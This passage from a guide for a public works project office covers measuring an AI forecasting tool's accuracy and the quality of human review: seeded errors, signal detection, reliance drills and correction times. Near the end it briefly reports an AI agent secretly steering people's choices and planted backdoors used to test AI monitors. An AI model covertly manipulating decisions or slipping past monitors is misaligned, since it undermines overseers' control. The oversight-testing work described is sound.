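The tool seems fine for roads, and three schools are too few to judge it on. For drainage, a sound tool would do this badly less than 0.1% of the time if the schemes are independent. But if all six late schemes were waiting for the same gas company, the tool may have missed one event rather than six.

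The PMO should count one forecast per project, made at the same stage, such as the funding gate. Otherwise a late project with 24 monthly forecasts could count 24 times. The PMO should also include every project whose P80 date has passed, finished or not, because leaving out unfinished projects would remove some of the worst delays. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) supports this caution. The 111 Norwegian projects it covers cost 5% less than budgeted on average, but it warns of large projects still under construction that have trouble with costs and schedules.

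Human estimators are not perfectly calibrated either. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) puts the budgets of large Norwegian state projects at about P85, so about 15% should overrun. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that about 25% of 96 projects did. It describes this cost performance as reasonably good, and by international standards it is, but if the projects were independent, sound P85 budgets would produce at least that many overruns less than 1% of the time. Australian transport estimates look worse. According to Infrastructure Magazine's *Getting infrastructure megaproject cost estimates right*, recent business cases put the P90 cost about 7% above the P50, while the Grattan Institute found that the actual gap averaged 49% among completed projects. An office considering dropping an AI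 tool should compare the tool's record with figures like these, because people would produce the replacement forecasts.

Even a hundred projects may not reveal gradual drift. The Concept research programme (2016) reported that 80% of Norwegian public projects finished within budget, and the 2022 study put the figure at about 75%. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Late, altered and missing outcomes

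*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. In 15 of them, outcomes arrived late, never arrived, or disappeared because somebody acted on the tool's output. Eight sources offered ways to deal with this, mostly substitute measures. Naveed and colleagues consider the reliability of these measures an open problem. All of these difficulties also occur in projects.

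The culvert may take two years to finish, and a large scheme much longer. By then, the supplier may have updated the tool several times. As with managers' overrides, interim milestones give earlier results, so the PMO can have the tool forecast a P80 date for the permit, the end of design and the start of digging. Ten projects with three milestones each give 30 results, although these are not independent, because a project with a late permit will probably start digging late too. Interim milestones also give little information about problems that arise near the end, such as a failed inspection.

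A correct warning can look wrong after someone acts on it. Suppose the tool forecasts that a school extension will finish in March, two months late. The sponsor pays for a second crew, and the work finishes in January. Compared with the actual finish date, the forecast is two months out, although it may have been right about what would have happened without the second crew. If the supplier retrains the tool on that result without knowing about the crew, the tool may give fewer such warnings.

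If the PMO records what managers did after each forecast, it can set aside the cases where they acted. However, managers tend to act on the most worrying forecasts, so the remaining cases are not typical. The PMO can make a better comparison by hiding some forecasts from decision-makers. It could choose one in ten routine milestones at random and withhold the tool's forecasts for them until the milestone passes. The project team would plan those milestones as it did before the office bought the tool. The sample should exclude gate reviews and anything that concerns safety, and someone outside the project should read the hidden forecasts and release any that point to serious harm. A small office will collect few hidden forecasts, so they are better for finding large errors than small ones.

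Portfolio ranking is harder to check, since nobody builds the rejected proposals. *Norwegian state project model* shows that of 128 appraised project concepts, 71 were rejected or put on hold and 57 went on to the next stage. The accepted proposals are not a fair sample, because a proposal is more likely to rank near the top if the tool overestimates its benefits. Accepted proposals will therefore tend to deliver less than the tool estimated, even if its errors average zero across all proposals.

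The office can ask an independent estimator to appraise a random sample of rejected proposals without seeing the tool's figures. This shows where the estimator and the tool disagree, but not which was right. When several proposals fall close to the funding line, the office can also choose among them at random, so that it builds some that ranked slightly lower and learns how they turn out.

### Triggers for an unscheduled review

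A yearly comparison catches some problems too late. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends setting alert thresholds and escalation paths and naming responsible staff in advance. The public works office could do this for its AI tool.

| Trigger | First step |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version | Rerun a fixed set of past forecasts before anyone uses the new version |
| 12 or fewer of the last 20 P80 dates hold | Compare project types and look for a shared delay |
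| One error threatens safety or could cost £200,000 | Stop using that type of output until someone finds the cause |
| Someone wants to use the tool on a new kind of project, such as a tunnel | Treat the tool as untested |
| Permit rules, prices or accounting codes change sharply | Check the next forecasts by hand |

Rerunning past forecasts with the new version also shows how much of the old version's record still applies. If the new version gives nearly the same dates from the same data, the old results remain reasonable evidence. If the dates move a lot, the PMO has to build a new record. The contract should therefore require notice of updates and, if possible, let the PMO keep the old version for a few weeks.

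The threshold of 12 is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. A sound tool would reach it about 3% of the time if projects were independent. A tool whose "P80" dates hold only 65% of the time would stay below it about 60% of the time, so staying below it is only weak evidence that the tool is sound. Adding more triggers would produce more false alarms. If the PMO checked five project types every quarter, and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it could expect one false alarm a year from a sound tool.

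Software can watch for some of these changes, but many methods for detecting changes in data fail without any visible sign, according to research by Lu and colleagues cited in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026). A supplier's dashboard may therefore show no alerts even when something has changed. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. The sectors with evaluations included finance, telecommunications, healthcare and government, but not construction or project management. There is little documentation of how PMOs monitor AI tools in practice, so the office should treat its triggers as a starting point and adjust them with experience.

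Anyone who finds a serious error should send an incident report to the head of the PMO, with a copy to the assurance team. The report should give the tool's version, the output, the action people took and any other projects that might have the same problem. Sponsors of affected projects need to know about the error before their next funding decision. If it affected a member of staff, the legal adviser needs to know too.

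The supplier should receive the report too. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and the organisations that adopt a tool to check that people use it safely. A similar division suits projects, because the supplier can see whether other customers have the same fault, while only the office knows how its projects turned out. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were unsure whether to report a model's odd behaviour to the same place as an ordinary security flaw, so the contract should name one contact for both.

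### Restricting, retraining, suspending and re-approving

Projects met 11 of the 20 forecast dates, and most of the misses were in drainage, so the head of the PMO should suspend only the tool's date forecasts for drainage projects. If the poor results had begun with the June update, returning to the earlier version might be enough. Suspending all date forecasts makes sense if the fault affects every project type, or if nobody can tell which types it affects.

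The cause may also lie outside the model. If drainage managers enter their progress a month late, for example, retraining the tool will help less than getting the data on time.

Evidence from software projects is mixed on whether retraining on recent projects corrects drift. *Analyzing the Stationarity Process in Software Effort Estimation Datasets* (2021) describes one study of 16 projects in which estimates based on only the five most recent were better than the project managers' own. In a Finnish dataset, using only recent projects did not improve the estimates. An office with seven finished drainage schemes would also have very little data left for training if it discarded the older ones.

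A retrained tool is a new version and needs a new approval. The PMO should repeat the original test on drainage schemes that the supplier did not use for retraining, then run the tool without acting on its dates until several milestones have passed. The assurance team should see the results before the head of the PMO lifts the restriction. The approval should name the version and the project types it covers. It should expire after a year, so that someone has to review the record again even if no trigger has occurred.

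## Measuring whether oversight works

The PMO can use its log to work out how often the tool is wrong, but it needs different evidence to find out whether the analyst catches those mistakes.

### What different records can prove

Sign-offs, training certificates and minutes spent are evidence that a review took place. They are easy to collect and can expose a failure, since a forecast that nobody opened was not reviewed. They cannot show that the review had the tangible, positive effect on outcomes that EDPS (2025) expects of effective oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to maintain control but weaken it in practice.

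Review time is especially easy to misread. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst looks far more productive, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Setting a minimum review time doesn't ensure careful review either, because an analyst can leave a file open without reading it.

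The office wants better project results, but its 40 projects are too few to detect an improvement. Suppose cost overruns vary between projects with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and good review lowers the average overrun by three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need about 700 projects with the review and 700 without it.

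Evidence that reviewers catch errors is more practical to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests that collect this evidence. A checklist might include whether the reviewer knows about automation bias and whether a stop button exists. In a test, reviewers work with the system for a set period while someone counts the bad outputs they detect and correctly override. Tests take more time and require people who can design experiments, and an organisation has to decide whether to repeat them after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But every item on a checklist can be ticked while the reviewer still misses most errors, so a project office should test the people who review its most important forecasts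 even when the checklist result is clear.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects, is the easiest number to take from a review log. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 200 recommendations, about five months' work for the office's analyst, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
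|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed | 9 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Total overrides | 21 | 21 |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 15% |
| False-override rate | 5% | 10% |
| Errors left after review | 17 | 35 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.90 | 0.25 |

If nobody had reviewed anything, there would have been 20 errors. Reviewer A removes a few of them, while Reviewer B adds 15. The override rate hides this because it mixes good overrides with bad ones. With an error rate q, a detection rate h and a false-override rate f:

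Override rate = q·h + (1 − q)·f

Many combinations of h and f give an override rate of 10.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison exposes a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes, but it would not expose Reviewer B, whose override rate nearly matches the tool's 10% error rate.

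The percentage of correct decisions is not a much better measure. Reviewer A scores 91.5% and Reviewer B 82.5%, but someone who approved everything without reading it would score 90%.

Signal detection theory offers a better measure. As Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains, it separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the readiness to give one answer rather than the other. Each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who overrides it if the suspicion passes some threshold. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is:

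d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For Reviewer A, d′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90. For Reviewer B, d′ = −1.036 − (−1.282) = 0.25, which is close to the 0 expected from overriding at random.

Wixted gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. Their average accuracy across old and new faces is 84% and 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. The second person's memory is just as good, but they say "yes" more readily.

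The threshold still matters to a project office. With the same d′ of 1.90, a more suspicious Reviewer A could catch 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations but wrongly change 36 correct ones, leaving 39 errors instead of 17. Yet if a missed error costs £200,000 and a wrong override £20,000, as in the earlier funding-gate example, the total cost would fall from £1.78 million to £1.32 million. An office should therefore report both rates along with d′. Telling reviewers to be stricter moves the threshold, whereas better information or training may raise d′.

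*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to reviewers looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. When d′ is low, their account suggests checking whether the reviewer had the relevant information, noticed it, and interpreted it correctly.

A reviewer can get a perfect detection rate by rejecting every recommendation. Doing so does not produce a high d′, provided the test also includes correct recommendations. Wixted notes that researchers surprisingly often test only one kind of item, which makes it impossible to separate ability from a habit of giving the same answer.

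### How to plant errors

In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the 20 wrong recommendations, but an office can test its oversight with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the recommendations. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes a careful method: establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing one known change. In the public works office, the assurance team could run the test, since it does not report to the PMO.

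1. The team agrees the rules with the reviewers before it starts. Reviewers know that tests will happen but not when, and they know who will see their results. The office promises not to discipline anyone for a missed seeded error.
2. The team picks a real recommendation and confirms that it is correct. It then makes one change that resembles a mistake the tool has made before. For example, it might remove the cost of traffic control from a £2.1 million road forecast, leaving £1.8 million.
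3. The altered forecast enters the analyst's queue in the usual format and on an ordinary day. Only two people know about it.
4. The software keeps the altered version out of every business case, schedule and contract. If someone urgently needs the forecast, the team ends the test and releases the real one.
5. The analyst passes only by identifying the missing cost. Rejecting the forecast for an unrelated reason doesn't count.
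6. Once the analyst has decided, the team restores the correct version, confirms that no copy of the altered one remains, and explains the error within a day.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares ordinary instructions with an explicit request to look for errors. The office could include such a request with half of its seeded errors. If the analyst catches far more of those, they are probably missing the others through inattention rather than lack of knowledge.

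If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 39% to 78%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval is still 50% to 69%. An office that seeds two errors a month could notice that a reviewer has stopped checking, but could not detect a drop in the detection rate from 60% to 50%.

### Reliance drills and the case against them

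*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such tests a routine part of risk management. In a "reliance drill", an investigator deliberately worsens the output of an AI system that people use at work and watches whether they follow it. The paper defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, so missing a seeded error does not by itself prove over-reliance. An analyst who knows nothing about traffic control might also have left the cost out of an estimate made without AI. Ghanem's indicators include how many seeded faults a reviewer catches without AI help, which would help to distinguish over-reliance from a lack of knowledge.

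Hunter and colleagues consider several objections:

- A drill could do real harm if someone acts on the false advice. They would let staff suspend drills in an emergency, and would confine drills to a training environment where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command.
- Staff may become anxious if they might be tricked at any moment. Investigators should therefore monitor morale.
- People may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. A conversation after each drill should explain that the AI is also often right.
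- Some may switch to AI tools that the organisation does not monitor. The same conversation can cover why those tools may be unreliable or insecure.

They would give someone who fails a simple warning first, then training if the problem continues. If many people fail, they would look for a fault in how the organisation works. In a project office, the fault may be that the analyst has too little time.

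These answers are reasonable, but there is little evidence that drills make people rely on AI more sensibly. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and another with it. A third would also use AI, but it would give deliberately wrong advice on one or two questions, and the students would then get feedback. If the third group followed less bad advice but scored worse overall, the drill would have made them too suspicious of the AI. The paper gives no trial results.

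Similar tests are common elsewhere. Companies send their staff fake scam emails, and US airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real passengers' bags. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Test results can easily go missing, however. The US government's audit office blamed gaps in the airports' reported results on incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading, and recommended that airports enter results by hand where necessary (GAO, 2016).

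The proposed rate of planted mistakes would also need to change for projects. In Hunter and colleagues' hypothetical medical example, one AI-drafted email in a thousand contains a planted mistake. At 200 recommendations a month, the public works office would plant one every five months and learn almost nothing. Planting two among the analyst's 40 monthly checks would be more informative. If the tool's own error rate is 5%, however, this would double the number of mistakes the analyst sees, which may make the analyst more alert than usual. The extra alertness would benefit the projects but make the measured detection rate slightly too high.

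Reviewers can game a drill by warning each other or learning what seeded errors look like, and managers can game it by planting obvious errors. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly.

### Checking for errors that nobody planted

Real mistakes may be harder to spot than seeded ones. In a blind second review, another qualified person checks a random sample of the same recommendations without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The sample should include both accepted and overridden recommendations, and a third person settles disagreements. This can reveal both missed errors and wrong overrides. The ICO also wants organisations to be able to re-review and overturn decisions in case a reviewer is "rogue".

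The overlap between the errors two reviewers find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. This assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Ghanem points to research on software reliability in which independent teams failed on the same difficult cases far more often than chance would predict. If reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, more than one remains.

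Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" is the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors seeded independently. Suppose the analyst misses eight of 20 seeded errors (40%), while second reviews and later outcomes show that the analyst missed six of the tool's ten real errors (60%). The ratio is 1.5, which suggests that the seeded errors were too easy or that the analyst shares some of the tool's blind spots, though ten real errors are too few to be sure. Ghanem hypothesizes that the ratio is higher when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own.

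Two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time, so the office should report errors found rather than agreement. The software should also hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, because reviewers who confer no longer give independent opinions.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

Forecast value added compares the tool's forecast with the forecast after review. The office can also record a person's estimate for the same milestone, made without the tool, to see whether the tool helps. Suppose the person's estimates miss the actual date by an average of five weeks, the tool's forecasts by four, and the reviewed forecasts by four and a half. The reviewed forecasts are then more accurate than the person's estimates, but accepting the tool's forecasts unchanged would have been better still.

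If the analyst writes down an estimate before seeing the tool's, the office gets all three figures with little extra work. But a quick estimate understates how well a person could forecast with two days to work on it. An outside estimator should produce a few full forecasts without AI for randomly selected milestones.

Lijo proposes comparing the time and the remaining errors in work done with and without AI. In both cases, an auditor who does not know how people produced the work counts the errors afterwards. If AI saves time but lets more errors through, the useful figure is the cost per error at which the saving disappears:

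Break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes for each extra error. The arrangement is worthwhile only if an extra error takes less than ten hours to fix.

The average effect of AI does not show how often it helps. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which developers worked on 246 software tasks with or without early-2025 AI tools. Nobody did the same task both ways, so the data are compatible with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. An office that randomly assigns whole forecasts to one method or the other will face the same limit.

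### Following an error through the whole system

Even a good reviewer cannot catch errors in outputs they never see. Yorke makes this point about public services, where oversight depends partly on how the system selects outputs for review. In the public works office, the analyst checks 40 of the 200 monthly recommendations. If errors are spread evenly and the analyst catches 60% of those in the recommendations checked, the office catches only 12% of all errors, apart from any that project managers report. The analyst checks all ten of the most important recommendations, so the office catches 60% of the errors in that group. The office accepted this difference when it chose its review tiers, but its sponsors should not mistake the analyst's detection rate for the office's.

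The most developed proposal for measuring the whole system comes from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examine companies where AI agents do much of the research, other AI systems monitor them, and human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of the activity. They suggest planting flaws throughout this activity, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, researchers have tested some of the monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

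US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. Besides the airport images, Pistillo and colleagues cite clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They also caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate detection in ordinary work. Tests should also include the people who use the equipment. In an earlier airport case, GAO found that the Transportation Security Administration had assessed its body scanners' performance without measuring how well operators handled the items the scanners flagged.

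For major decisions, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring how many the responsible people reject. They cite a trial in which an AI agent secretly promoted one option and people chose it 86% of the time. A project office could try this with its steering committee, but only in a rehearsal, because mistakenly approving a planted proposal in a real gate review could release money.

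An organisation could raise its end-to-end score by planting flaws only where it already monitors closely. The assurance team should therefore plant flaws in every type of output, including those nobody routinely reviews.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose timing each correction in three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so faster detection would have shortened the incident very little.

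Errors in a project can also persist after someone notices them. Suppose the tool omits a gas main from a risk list on 1 March, the analyst notices on 10 March, and the business case keeps the old budget until 2 April. The error lasted 32 days, 23 of them after the analyst had caught it, so training the analyst would not fix the main delay. An average of such times can mislead because it leaves out errors that nobody found. Seeded errors have a known starting date, so the office can count those that reviewers still have not found after 30 days. To stop people closing a case early, it should count an error as corrected only when every affected document is right.

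### Indicators that explain a poor result

Ghanem lists indicators for each condition that effective review depends on. They come from a conceptual article with no new experiment, but most transfer easily to projects. Several measure activity rather than results, so they are most useful for explaining a low detection rate.

| Condition | Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Seeded errors caught without AI help | The reviewer prepares for the test but not for daily work |
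| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | Someone leaves files open, or clears the queue by approving everything |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | People fill the fields with "n/a" or copied text |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with an estimate recorded before the AI's; how often the two differ | The reviewer types any number to unlock the screen |
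| Vigilance | Seeded errors caught over time; override rate compared with the tool's error rate | Reviewers recognise the tests, or override at random |
| Independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | The chart looks independent but the reviewer's bonus depends on the project |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to halt it in a drill | Staff know about the drill and wait beside the button |

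### A set of measures for the public works office

The office could start with five measures.

| Measure | How the office runs it | How people could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Assurance team plants two errors a month in the analyst's queue | Rejecting more of everything; sharing tips | Report the false-override rate beside it; vary the errors and dates |
| False-override rate and real errors missed | An estimator blindly reviews ten of the analyst's 40 checks each month | Conferring; going easy on a colleague | Hide the first decision; a third person settles disagreements |
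| Time from error to correction | Software records when an error appears, when someone finds it and when every document is right | Recording the error late; closing it early | Automatic dates; count seeded errors that nobody found |
| End-to-end detection | Twice a year, assurance team plants ten errors across all three tiers in a test copy of the system | Planting errors only where people look | Choose the locations at random |
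| Forecast error for the person, the tool and the two together | PMO compares the three figures each quarter for milestones that have passed | Careless first estimates that make the reviewed figure look good | An outside estimator produces a few full forecasts |

The two monthly checks would take about five and a half hours, or about £640 at the analyst's rate, if each seeded error takes an hour to prepare and each second review takes 20 minutes. The assurance team and the estimator do most of this work, so it does not use up the analyst's 40 hours. The other measures take more time, but the office can spread them over the year.

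The PMO should decide in advance what result would prompt action. With two seeded errors a month, the analyst sees 24 a year. An analyst who catches 60% of such errors on average would catch nine or fewer in a year only about 2% of the time, so a score of nine is a good reason to investigate. The PMO should first check whether that year's errors were unusually hard, the queue had grown, or the documents needed to spot the errors were unavailable. If the analyst had 12 minutes for checks that need 20, another training course is unlikely to help.
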